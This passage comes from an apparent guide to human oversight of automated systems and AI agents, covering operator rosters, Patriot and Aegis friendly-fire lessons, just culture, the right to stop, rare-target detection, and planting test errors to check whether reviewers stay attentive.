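Unaided practice on real work can harm the people who depend on it. A patient who comes on a practice day may get a worse examination than one who comes the next day, and she gains nothing from the doctor's future skill. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they didn't. At those rates, doctors working without AI would miss adenomas in about eight more patients for every 100 colonoscopies.

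Patients may lose less than this on unaided days. Zhou's own hospital tried an AI system for three months and found no significant difference. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes that many of the extra adenomas found with AI are tiny, and that no randomised trial has yet shown that AI in colonoscopy reduces cancer or deaths from it. In the Norwegian trial, AI did not help experienced doctors find more, so their patients would apparently have lost little without it. It did help inexperienced doctors, who presumably also need the most practice.

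Simulation can provide some of the practice without putting anyone at risk. A doctor could watch recorded colonoscopies with the AI's marks hidden, mark every growth she sees, and then compare her marks with the confirmed findings. This trains her to spot growths and gives her feedback that she doesn't get on a normal day working without the AI. It doesn't train her to steer the camera behind a fold of the bowel, where a growth may be hidden. She also knows that she is being tested, so a good score doesn't prove that she looks as carefully at the end of a working week.

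For practice that has to happen on real patients, a hospital could have the doctor examine each stretch of bowel without AI, then switch it on for a second look before moving further. The patient still gets the AI's help, and the doctor learns at once what she missed, but the procedure takes longer. Airlines can also divide practice between simulation and real work. Pilots can practice engine failures in the simulator and fly by hand with passengers on board only in good weather and light traffic, with the other pilot free to monitor. The general rule is to use simulation for rare and dangerous situations, and real work for skills that a simulator reproduces badly, at times when someone can catch a mistake.

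### A one-week roster

A hypothetical company runs 40 driverless shuttles on weekdays from 9:00 to 16:30. The shuttles need help as often as the cars in the earlier example, so one operator at the live desk has a utilisation of 50%. Software suggests a route around each obstacle, and the operator approves it or draws her own. The company employs four operators, A, B, C and D.

Three of them rotate each day in half-hour turns. The pattern below repeats every 90 minutes.

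| Time | Live desk | Backup | Away from screens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | A | B | C |
| 9:30 | B | C | A |
| 10:00 | C | A | B |

Each operator leaves the screens for half an hour right after her turn at the live desk. She rests for at least ten minutes and can spend the remaining time writing up incidents or talking to the maintenance team. One of these half-hours is her lunch break. The backup does paperwork beside the live desk and takes any request that has waited one minute. If ten shuttles stop at once, two people can reach the last one after about 12 minutes, compared with 27 for one person.

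The fourth operator practises in the morning and covers for absences during the rest of the day.

| Day | Rotating | Practising, 10:00 to 11:30 |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | A, B, C | D: recorded requests with the software's suggestions hidden |
| Tuesday | B, C, D | A: the same |
| Wednesday | C, D, A | B: the same |
| Thursday | D, A, B | C: the same |
| Friday | A, B, C | D: simulated power cut with ten shuttles stopped |

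For the recorded requests, the operator draws a route and then sees the software's suggestion and what actually happened. No passenger depends on her answer. The operators take turns at the Friday drill, so each does it once every four weeks.

Each person spends two and a half hours a day at the live desk while in the rotation. The company pays for 150 hours of work a week to keep one person watching for 37.5. It needs one employee for every ten shuttles, though it might advertise that one operator can supervise 40. A competitor that kept a single person at the desk all day would pay a quarter as much in wages, and might see no difference in its results for months.

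If one operator is ill, the fourth covers for her and misses practice, which does little harm if it happens occasionally. The manager should record the missed session and reschedule it, because practice is the easiest thing on the roster to cancel. If two are ill, the remaining two can still alternate at the live desk, but there is no backup. The manager could take 20 shuttles off the road, which would bring the average wait down to about a minute, or ask both operators to work through their breaks. She should decide between these when she writes the roster, because at 8:45 in the morning, with passengers waiting, she will be tempted to cancel the breaks.

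## Incentives, reporting and authority to stop: what leaders must reward and permit

A manager who cancels the breaks to keep all 40 shuttles on the road is probably doing what her own bosses reward. If they praise her for a day with no cancelled shuttles and never ask whether operators took their breaks, she will cancel the breaks again, and her operators will learn that running every shuttle matters more than watching carefully. The US Army and the US Navy have taught their crews very different lessons of this kind about similar machines.

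### Patriot and Aegis

The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis both track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide missiles to shoot them down. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares how the two services use them. The two systems have nearly the same operating modes. With either one, operators can identify a radar contact themselves or let the system do it. The system can then pick out threats and wait for a person to fire, or it can fire by itself unless a person stops it.

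During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. Kahn and colleagues count a third friendly-fire incident, in which someone mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site. The fullest inside account is *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s.

When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. Engineers had adapted that mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower, more crowded airspace, where contacts are much easier to misidentify. But in the 1991 Gulf War, crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which left too little time for people to direct each step, and the Army was very pleased with the mode afterward. Hawley thinks that self-congratulation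 led to complacency. He warned colleagues in 1992, without success. The Army went on to shorten training and staff its crews with less experienced people, and its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default.

The loss of the F-18 shows how an added human check can fail. After the Tornado incident, commanders had units keep their launchers on standby so that the system could not fire until someone had taken a second look. Then radar interference produced a false missile track. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile in its path and homed in on the F-18.

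An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the shot in flight. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do and what their commanders encouraged.

The Navy gives people more of the work. Several qualified sailors help identify each air contact, and they can do so by hand even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode. In a 1991 training manual, the Navy warned them that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might be malfunctioning. Human involvement did not prevent a mistake in July 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing. The crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time and had intelligence warnings of an attack, reported a military aircraft descending.

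| | Army, Patriot | Navy, Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Default setting | Automatic engagement, under the 2002 guidance | Preference for human decisions, with automatic functions available |
| Training | Short, with an emphasis on rote drills | Continuous, with warnings that equipment may fail |
| Doctrine | React fast, because missiles leave little time | Get several units to look at a doubtful contact; if time is short, assume it is hostile |
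| Command expectation | Trust the system | The watch team is responsible |

The comparison shows that leaders can build very different habits around similar automation, but not that the Navy's habits are safer. Vincennes alone killed about a hundred times as many people as the two Patriot shootdowns. Patriot crews in Iraq also had to defend against ballistic missiles, which the Vincennes crew did not. Nobody can calculate an accident rate for either service without knowing how many friendly or civilian aircraft each correctly left alone. The Navy also wrote the 1991 manual three years after Vincennes and may have been responding to it.

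Changes within one service are a little more informative, because the machine stays roughly the same. After 2003 the Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong, added oversight of decisions to fire, and taught trainees how to question the system's identifications. But it did not lengthen training much, and it still moves people out of crew jobs before they become really proficient. It seems to have found it easier to tell crews to be sceptical than to give them time to learn how. Hawley reports that in tests of new software, crews still make mistakes like those of 2003, especially when events depart from the script.

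ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper on AI weapons, puts more weight on design, arguing that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a military has fielded a system. The F-18 case partly supports this. Patriot's automatic mode gave operators few points at which they could influence a decision, and better leadership would not have added more. But in 1984 the Army had the same mode and told crews to leave it off, so leaders could choose whether crews used it.

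### Accountability and bonuses

Many leaders would respond to a shootdown by making individuals answer for their decisions. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested a similar approach on professional pilots in simulated flights with computerised displays, where some events gave the pilots an opportunity to rely wrongly on the automation. Making pilots accountable did not significantly affect their performance, but pilots who said they felt accountable for their own performance double-checked the automation more.

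The experimenters tried to make pilots feel accountable, but it didn't work. Conscientiousness may explain both why some pilots feel more accountable and why they check more. Leaders can still avoid weakening people's sense of accountability, for example by not punishing someone for a shot she had no real chance to stop.

Financial rewards also have a mixed record. In an experiment reported in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they completed at least six ratings and got at least 80% right. The bonus did not raise overall accuracy, with or without AI help. Vasconcelos and colleagues had earlier found that larger rewards reduced over-reliance, so the effect probably depends on the task. A reward can only increase effort, so it won't help a rater who lacks the knowledge to spot an error.

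Accuracy bonuses work especially badly when failures are rare. If one request in 100 is dangerous, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99% of the time, so she would earn a bonus for 95% accuracy without reading any requests. The employer would have to reward her for the dangerous requests she catches, which requires knowing how many there were.

### Targets for speed and volume

Some rewards clearly change behaviour, often in the wrong direction. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that real review is possible only while proper reviews take no more time than the reviewers have. Suppose a manager expects 200 approvals a day, a proper review takes six minutes, and the reviewer has seven hours. She needs 1,200 minutes and has 420, enough for 35% of the work. Either 130 requests a day go unread or each of the 200 gets about two minutes.

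The shortage of reviewer time tends to last because AI can increase the number of items much faster than hiring and training can add reviewer time, and nothing limits submissions to the number that reviewers can check. The reviewer or her employer remains accountable throughout the shortage.

Complacency is hard for leaders to see. Review can become a reflex long before anything goes wrong, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). In Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop*, a researcher reports that people relied more over time on AI systems that gave them direct answers, and then became worse at noticing even obvious errors. A manager who tracked only output would have seen an improvement and missed that decline.

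Paying by volume makes this worse. Suppose a company pays £1 per completed review. A careful reviewer does ten an hour and a careless one does 30, so the careless one earns £20 more an hour. If she lets through one more bad request in every 300, and each costs the company £5,000, her carelessness costs it £500 an hour. Paying this way makes sense only if each of the 20 extra reviews is worth more than £25 to the company. The manager who set the rate may never do this sum, because her monthly figures show the gain but not the loss, which appears months later in someone else's figures.

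A reviewer who needs six minutes per request can properly review 70 a day. If she receives 200, her manager should cap her reviews at 70 and decide openly what to do with the other 130. The manager could hire more reviewers, let the requests wait, or stop requiring approval for those that could do little harm. Reviewers should also earn the same for a rejection as for an approval, even when the rejection takes longer to write up.

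Managers also respond to targets. Uber's leaders pushed for test miles, and the person who ran the tests was also in charge of their safety. A manager whose bonus depends on output alone has a reason to accept fast reviews without asking how they became so fast.

### The four parts of a safety management system

A safety management system is meant to make leaders look for such problems before an accident. FAA's *Safety Management System*, a guide from the US aviation regulator, divides it into four parts. At the water company's treatment works, they might look like this:

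1. Safety policy sets objectives and says who answers for them. The chief executive signs a commitment to stop dosing whenever a check looks wrong, even if it means a shortage.
2. Safety risk management identifies hazards, assesses them and chooses controls. The works engineer works out what happens if the chlorine controller drifts at night, and the company decides on a check every four hours.
3. Safety assurance finds out whether the controls still work, through audits, staff reports and data. The safety manager discovers that operators skip a fifth of the 2 a.m. checks.
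4. Safety promotion covers training and communication. Operators hear what the company found and what it changed.

The system depends on problems found in the third step, assurance, going back to risk management. When assurance shows that a control isn't working, someone there should reconsider the control itself. The safety manager's finding should lead the company to ask why people skip the check at 2 a.m. and whether an alarm would work better, rather than to send out a reminder, which leaves the control unchanged.

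The Army had warnings it could have fed into such a loop. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in 1991, and similar incidents in later tests. By his account, the Army acted on neither, and the changes it did make to training and crews before 2003 were in the wrong direction.

US airlines must now run all four parts. Federal rules in the eCFR gave airlines that already had an accepted system until 28 May 2025 to meet the current requirements. A regulator can check that the documents exist more easily than it can check whether a finding has ever changed anything.

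### Protecting people who report lapses

Assurance relies on operators to report lapses that nobody else saw. They will soon stop if the first one to report is punished, but few employers would promise to forgive every lapse. The EU's 2014 regulation on aviation reporting tries to balance these concerns. An employer may not treat staff worse because of what they disclose in a report, and nobody may use the report against them in disciplinary proceedings. Organisations and governments may not use the information to assign blame.

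The protection has two exceptions. The first is wilful misconduct, and the second is a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility, where this causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety. People in aviation call this approach "just culture". Staff are not punished for mistakes in line with their training and experience, but they can be punished for gross negligence or deliberate violations.

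Inattention fits this scheme badly. An operator who hasn't seen a failure for months may no longer find the risk obvious, though everyone else will after an accident. Hawley saw this hindsight bias in the board that wanted to reprimand the Patriot officer. A student thesis at Lund University, *A system safety perspective of 'Gross Negligence'* (2023), concluded that it was unrealistic to expect a single European understanding of where acceptable behaviour ends.

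Choices, such as taking out a phone, are easier to judge than lapses of attention. If an operator's mind wandered, her manager could find out how often her colleagues miss the same check. If most of them do, the cause is more likely to be the shift than the operator. The manager should also decide what each kind of lapse deserves without considering the outcome. Suppose two operators miss the 2 a.m. check on different nights, and the chlorine level drifts on only one of them. Disciplining only the operator on duty that night would punish her for bad luck, because both made the same mistake.

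Staff should know who will judge whether their behaviour was unacceptable. Organisations should define both the process for making that judgement and the people involved in it, according to a declaration on just culture hosted by the EU's railway agency (ERA, 2022). An operator would care a great deal whether the person judging her had also set her targets.

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2020) reviewed how the regulation had worked. The number of reports rose from just over 200,000 in 2015 to 291,458 in 2019, probably because people were more willing and more often required to report, rather than because flying had become more dangerous. Over a similar period, the accident rate fell from 3.5 to 1.3 per million flights. The Commission thought the regulation had likely contributed to this fall, but could not separate its effect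 from those of other safety improvements.

It also found that 11 member states had not named a body to enforce the protections, so a pilot there who suffered for reporting had no designated office to complain to. Small organisations also struggled to keep reporters anonymous. The treatment works has one operator per shift, so a report about Tuesday's 2 a.m. check would identify her even without her name, and her protection depends on how her manager behaves.

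### Questioning and backup in nuclear operations

Reports come after a lapse, but the US Navy's reactor programme tries to get crews to catch problems while they are still small. A former reactor operator writing in Power Magazine recalls instructors drilling recruits in seven principles, including procedural compliance, a questioning attitude and forceful backup, which means stepping in when a colleague is about to make a mistake.

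Drilling Contractor's *Learning from a zero-incident industry* lists questions that every crew member must keep asking. What is the worst thing that could happen? What is the most likely deviation, what would its early signs look like, and what will I do about it? A chlorine operator who asks these before her shift might answer that the most likely fault is a slow upward drift, that the hand sample would show it before the alarm sounded, and that she would stop the dosing and divert the water. This gives her something specific to look for, which an instruction to stay alert would not.

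Sailors may question, but they may not depart from a written procedure without formal approval, and they can lose a qualification until they correct a gap in their knowledge. The Army also drilled its Patriot crews in procedures, but Hawley complains that it taught them to carry out the steps without teaching them to doubt the system's output. He counts nuclear submarines among the organisations that stay wary, and says Patriot units are still not among them. He adds that becoming such an organisation is hard, and that several have had to build subcultures at odds with their parent organisations.

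The evidence that these habits reduce accidents is suggestive at best. Miller, Hammond and colleagues (2019) write that safety performance improves as safety culture does, citing work that includes *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014), a study of US nuclear plants. An older review for the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, found such evidence easier to find for chemical plants than for nuclear ones. Miller and colleagues advise organisations to start by changing what managers do.

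A link between culture and performance could also arise because people at a plant that runs smoothly rate its culture more highly. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), by the industry's trade body, NEI, credits 20 years of improvement to culture, an independent regulator, an industry body that promotes excellence, and rules that focus on the largest risks. Because these all acted together, nobody can say how much culture contributed. But the questions take little effort to ask, so a leader doesn't need strong evidence before trying them.

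### The right to stop

A questioning operator will sometimes want to stop the machine, and she will usually be wrong, because stopping can be worthwhile even when a fault is unlikely. Suppose stopping the dosing costs the water company £500 and letting a real fault run costs £20,000. Stopping then saves money on average whenever the chance of a fault is above one in 40. An operator who follows that rule perfectly may stop the dosing many times when there is no fault, and the company will still save money overall.

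If the operator has to explain every false alarm in writing, she will wait until she is nearly certain before calling a stop, and by then the water may have left the tank. Sterz and colleagues describe the same problem with overrides. The manager should therefore judge a stop by what the operator knew at the time, and thank her for a reasonable one that turned out to be unnecessary. If false alarms become too frequent, the company should improve the sensor or the test, because discouraging the operator from calling stops would also mean missing some real problems.

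The right to stop work also has to match the time available. *An Empirical Analysis of Human Performance and Nuclear Safety Culture* describes the NRC's idea of a workplace where employees can raise safety concerns with managers or the regulator without fear of retaliation. Raising concerns this way works for a worn valve or a bad roster, but it is too slow when a car is about to hit someone and the operator has to act first and explain later. A company should say when operators should report a concern and when they should stop the machine immediately. It should also say who may restart the work, because a right to stop means little if a supervisor can restart the machine a minute later without looking into the operator's doubt.

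Stopping isn't always safe. After the F-18 incident, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for units to get approval, so this effectively took Patriot out of combat. No more missiles came, which Hawley puts down to luck. Leaders need to work out beforehand what a safe stop would be. An AI agent may only need to pause before its next action, but one halfway through moving a customer database may have to finish or undo the move first.

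### Questions for a board or regulator

Every practice in this section can exist only on paper, so a board or regulator can learn more by asking for a recent example than by asking for the policy.

| Question | Suggests a working practice | Suggests only a written policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who last stopped the work over a false alarm, and what happened to her? | A dated case, with no penalty | Nobody remembers one |
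| How long does a proper review take, and how many does each person do? | Measured times that fit the shift | Only the number of reviews |
| How often do reviewers overrule the machine, and how often is it wrong? | Both figures, and an explanation of any gap | No overrides of a machine with known errors |
| What changed after the last ten reported lapses? | A new alarm, roster or procedure | Ten reminders to take care |
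| What happens after a lapse that does no harm? | The same response as when harm follows | Nothing, until there is an accident |
| What could reduce a manager's bonus? | Cancelled practice or unresolved reports | Missing the output target |
| Who chose the machine's default setting, and why? | A named person and a recent review | It came that way |

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a measurable error rate isn't reviewing it. If the machine is wrong 2% of the time and a reviewer has accepted 1,000 decisions in a row, she has probably accepted about 20 bad ones. Frequent overrides don't prove that she is reviewing well, because she may be overruling the machine when it is right.

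The answers a board gets depend on whom it asks. *Risk Assessments Frequently Asked Questions* (Naval Safety Command, 2025) describes three levels of assessment in the US Navy's safety management system: a unit assesses itself, a senior command assesses it, and then outsiders do. A board could copy this with little effort by separately asking the operations manager and a night-shift operator the same questions. If the manager says that anyone may stop the dosing and the operator says she would ring the manager first, the board should believe the operator and find out what happened to the last person who stopped it without ringing.

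## Checking that operators are still engaged

The night-shift operator may sincerely tell the board that she checks the chlorine dose carefully and still be wrong, because confidence is a poor guide to vigilance. Her record may not settle the question either, because she meets few faults. The controller drifts about 18 times a year and the works has eight operators, so each meets about two faults a year. An operator who catches 90% of faults will catch both in 81% of years. One who catches only half will catch both in 25% of years, and in those years nobody could tell the two operators apart by their records.

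Overall accuracy is even less informative, because a reviewer who approves everything unread is still right nearly every time if the machine rarely fails. To tell whether reviewers are paying attention, a manager must either give them more failures to catch or look for indirect signs.

### The rare-target effect

People are also worse at finding things that seldom appear. In a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when targets were present in 50% of searches, and 30% when they were present in only 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

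The effect occurs in skilled work too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary breast screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a separate session, where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed a much larger share of the same cancers in ordinary screening than in the separate session.

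*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to answer that nothing was there, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations, but they did not reliably become worse at telling a target from other items. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the true average is probably below 1.8. The shift was also larger in studies where people learned after every search whether they had been right. When targets are rare, that feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. An employer who tells a reviewer "correct" after every routine approval may therefore make her more inclined to approve.

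A newer explanation for why people miss rare targets is mind wandering, which is closer to complacency. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls, and after a quarter of the searches asked whether they had been thinking about something else. People whose minds had wandered missed more targets. Mind wandering accounted for most of the rare-target effect in most of the analyses, but Dewis and colleagues do not conclude that it explains all of it. The study used simple letters and self-reports, so the result may not fully apply to luggage or software.

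### Fictional threats in airport luggage

If operators miss failures partly because failures are rare, an employer can add artificial ones. The idea predates airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales quote the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who noted in 1964 that people had often suggested mixing artificial signals with real ones to help radar monitors and factory inspectors.

Many airports now use threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the images of some passengers' bags, usually 1% to 4% of them. When the screener presses a button to report a threat, the software immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. If it was, she examines the bag again without the added picture.

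Some evidence suggests that planting targets improves detection. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite research in which detection rose at airports that had adopted the system compared with airports that had not. They also ran four experiments in which students searched for rare letters and the experimenters planted extra targets. In one, students found 68% of the ordinary targets without planting and 76% with it.

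But the benefit was narrow. When students had to look for both a T and an O, and every planted target was a T, they got no better at finding Os. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at items resembling the targets planted most often, which may explain the result. The experimenters also planted targets in up to a quarter of all searches, far more often than an airport does. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, in earlier work by Wolfe's group, bursts of frequent targets with feedback were the only one of seven remedies that raised detection, and they also raised false alarms.

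Airports also use the fictional threats to measure screeners' performance. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million fictional threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more fictional threats also did better in the covert tests. For a screener with the average 79% chance of passing a covert test, a fictional-threat score one standard deviation higher would correspond to a chance of about 85%.

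But screeners found a larger share of the fictional threats than of the real items. One likely reason is that some of the fictional images look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the images, and the screeners judged 34% unrealistic. For example, a gun might lie on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would put it. Images were much more likely to be judged unrealistic when the threat was among loose items in a tray (65%) than when it was inside a bag (8%). An airport can use detection scores from these images to compare screeners or to follow them over time, but a score of 90% doesn't mean that screeners would catch 90% of real bombs.

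### Planting errors in a review queue

An employer can test people who supervise AI agents in a similar way. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving people who miss test items a break, a different task or retraining.

Suppose a company has an AI agent that prepares payments to suppliers, and each reviewer approves or rejects about 1,500 of them a month. The company plants 30 faulty payments, or 2%, in each reviewer's monthly queue. At six minutes per review, these take each reviewer three hours a month. Reviewers normally catch 27 of the 30, or 90%. The safety manager has to decide how low a reviewer's score must fall before she acts.

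If a reviewer catches each item independently with probability p, her chance of catching exactly k out of n is

C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Adding this up for every score from 0 to 23 gives the chance that she catches 23 or fewer. For a reviewer who is still at 90%, that chance is 2.6%. For one who has fallen to 70%, it is 84%. The table compares this rule with rules for smaller and larger numbers of items.

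| Items a month | Manager acts when reviewer catches | Flags a reviewer still at 90% | Flags a fall to 80% | Flags a fall to 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 or fewer | 1.3% | 12% | 35% |
| 30 | 23 or fewer | 2.6% | 39% | 84% |
| 60 | 48 or fewer | 1.5% | 55% | 97% |

Ten items a month are too few to be much use. Thirty will usually reveal a large drop in the share of errors a reviewer catches, but in most months they will miss a fall from 90% to 80%, which doubles the number of errors the reviewer lets through.

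If 20 reviewers all stay at 90%, the rule for 30 items will raise about six false alarms a year. The manager can cut this to about one every six years by waiting for two bad months in a row, but she will then take at least a month longer to notice a real problem, and will have only a 71% chance of flagging a fall to 70% after two months.

These figures assume that the items are equally difficult every month. Suppose reviewers catch 95% of easy items and 70% of hard ones, and a normal month has 24 easy items and six hard ones. If one month has 15 of each, the chance of flagging a perfectly attentive reviewer rises to about 25%. The company should set the mix of easy and hard items in advance and test new items on several good reviewers before using them.

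Reviewers may also recognise the test items. If a reviewer can tell that ten of the 30 are fakes, she will catch those even if she pays little attention to the rest. If her detection of the other 20 falls to 70%, the rule will flag her in only 39% of months instead of 84%. *Blind testing in firearms* notes that forensic analysts may behave differently when they know they are being tested, which can make them look more accurate than they are. The Houston Forensic Science Center therefore makes its test cases resemble real ones and submits them through the normal workflow, as Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019) describe in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*.

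Familiarity with test items is hard to distinguish from skill. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners' scores rose over the four years, although the airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year. The screeners may have become more skilled or learned the images. The payments company could tell the difference by comparing its operators' scores on new and old items.

Comparing reviewers with one another takes more items than spotting a large drop in one person. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners and the rest from chance. If k times as many items are used, a reliability of r becomes

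kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With 30 images instead of 100, k is 0.3 and the reliability falls to about 0.4. A manager who ranked reviewers on one month's results would be ranking them mostly by luck. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for anyone. Reaching that level took between 159 and 324 images, depending on the half-year.

The larger figure comes from the end of the study, when most screeners scored so high that the test could hardly distinguish between them. A manager learns very little from items that nearly everyone catches. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, had found the same problem with an easy set of images for cabin bags. Screeners' scores on odd and even days correlated at only 0.33, even with seven months of data. With a harder set for checked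 luggage, the correlation was 0.70 after one month.

The planted errors should also cover every kind of failure that matters. Based on Becker and colleagues' evidence, a company that plants only wrong bank details may get reviewers who spot those quickly but are no better at spotting duplicate invoices.

### Keeping planted errors out of live use

A planted payment that leaves the review queue will be sent as a real one unless something else stops it. With 20 reviewers, the company plants 7,200 payments a year, and reviewers who catch 90% of them will approve the other 720. If the only remaining barrier fails once in 1,000 times, it will let one through about every 17 months. A second barrier that is equally reliable and fails independently would make this extremely unlikely.

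As a first barrier, the planted payment could exist only on the review screen, so that pressing "approve" only records the reviewer's answer. Anthropic did something similar when it showed testers the text of dangerous commands that never ran. As a second barrier, the company can use account numbers that its bank has agreed to refuse. Someone should also count the planted items each evening and hold that day's payments if any are missing. When a reviewer misses an item, the software should tell her at once, so that she doesn't later treat the payment as real.

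Tests on physical processes need more care. At the treatment works, a false reading on the operator's screen could hide a real drift while the test lasts. It would be safer to give her a sample bottle with a known wrong chlorine level and have the shift supervisor ready to explain the test before she diverts any water. She would then take a real sample, just as the airport screener looks again at the real bag. Operators should treat every fault as real until someone tells them otherwise. If they start waiting to see whether an alarm is a test, the tests are doing harm and should stop.

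### Signs in the logs

Logs, which the software usually records anyway, can also show that a reviewer's attention is fading. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking how long reviews take, how often the reviewer disagrees with the agent, and whether she asks for more evidence when the stakes rise. All of these can also change for reasons other than fading attention.

| Sign | Worrying explanation | Innocent explanation | How to tell |
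|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews get shorter while approvals stay constant | She has stopped reading | She knows the work better, or the requests are simpler | Compare requests of similar length and difficulty |
| Complex requests take no longer than simple ones | She skims everything | The extra length is standard wording | Plant errors deep inside complex requests |
| She disagrees less often | She accepts whatever the agent proposes | The agent has improved | Have someone else recheck a sample of approvals |
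| She asks for less evidence | She has lost interest | The screen now shows the evidence without her asking | Check when the screen changed |

Rechecking approved requests can show whether rejections fell because the agent improved or because the reviewer became less careful. Suppose a reviewer handles 1,000 of an agent's requests a month and rejects 60 in January but only 20 in June. A colleague rechecks 300 approved requests from each month without knowing which month they came from. Three of the January requests, or 1%, should have been rejected. That implies about nine bad requests among the 940 approved in January. If all 60 rejections were right, the agent made about 69 errors that month and the reviewer caught 87% of them.

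If the colleague finds one bad request in the June sample, the agent made only about 23 errors that month and the reviewer caught 86% of them. The agent has improved, and the reviewer is as good as before. If she finds 15, the agent still made about 69 errors, and the reviewer caught only 29%. The log of disagreements would look the same in both cases. With such small samples, finding one more or one fewer bad request changes the estimate noticeably, but the difference between one and 15 is too large to be chance.

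Review time can rule out that someone read a request, but can't confirm it. At 240 words a minute, a 600-word request takes two and a half minutes to read, so a reviewer who approves it in four seconds hasn't read it. A reviewer who takes five minutes may have read it twice or may have been distracted. In the experiment by Dewis and colleagues, people whose minds had wandered took slightly longer to answer correctly that no target was there.

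The amount of activity is just as ambiguous. Dissanayake and colleagues concluded from their interviews that no single behaviour consistently marks good or poor oversight. A short instruction to an agent may be careless or efficient, and a long exchange may consist of someone typing "fix this" over and over. A change in the logs is therefore a reason for a manager to recheck some work or plant more test items, but it is too weak to justify a conclusion about the person.

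The agent may also have changed. Mitchell and colleagues propose checking whether its output becomes more confident or easier to skim as reviewers show signs of fatigue. If it does, the developer has a problem that training reviewers will not solve.

### Surveillance, stress and gaming

All of this is workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues admit, and they leave open how best to weigh its risks. An employer can learn a lot about an operator's day from a log of her every pause, including when she was ill or upset, and she has little power to refuse the monitoring.

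Planted test items seem easier to justify than most kinds of monitoring because they measure whether an operator catches errors without requiring a camera or a record of her keystrokes. They do briefly deceive her, which is more acceptable if she knows that tests happen but not when.

Testing may also be stressful, though this probably depends on what follows a low score. Becker and colleagues mention baggage screeners who said fictional threats made the work more engaging. But under EU rules, a screener who scores below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before returning to the X-ray screen. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners for their scores. A reviewer who fears for her job may reject good requests just to be safe.

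Someone who rejects everything will catch every planted error, so this measure is easy to game. Hofer and Schwaninger found that some cabin screeners almost never raised an alarm when no fictional threat was present, while one did so for 19% of bags. A few of those alarms may have been for real prohibited items, but a screener who raises alarms that often will score well whether or not she is good at telling bombs from harmless objects. The payments company should therefore also count how many good payments each reviewer rejects. Reviewers can also cheat by warning each other about test items, so the company should give them different ones.

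Several safeguards would answer most of these objections:

- Before testing starts, staff learn what the company records, who can see it and when the company deletes it.
- Each reviewer sees her own results first and can challenge an item she thinks was unfair.
- The safety manager holds individual results. The manager who sets pay sees only team averages.
- No bonus depends on the score.
- Few people can see or change the test items, and the system records who did. In 1999 a US government audit, *Follow-up Audit of Deployment of Explosives Detection Equipment* (1999), found no controls over the restricted passwords for an early threat image programme.

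The company also has to use what it collects. Uber recorded its test drivers but seldom watched the video. GAO, the US government's audit office, reported in 2016 that airports had failed to send fictional-threat results to the national database in every year it examined, which limited the use of those results for training. If nobody reviews the data, monitoring intrudes on staff without making anyone safer, and it would be better to stop.

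### Responding to a low score

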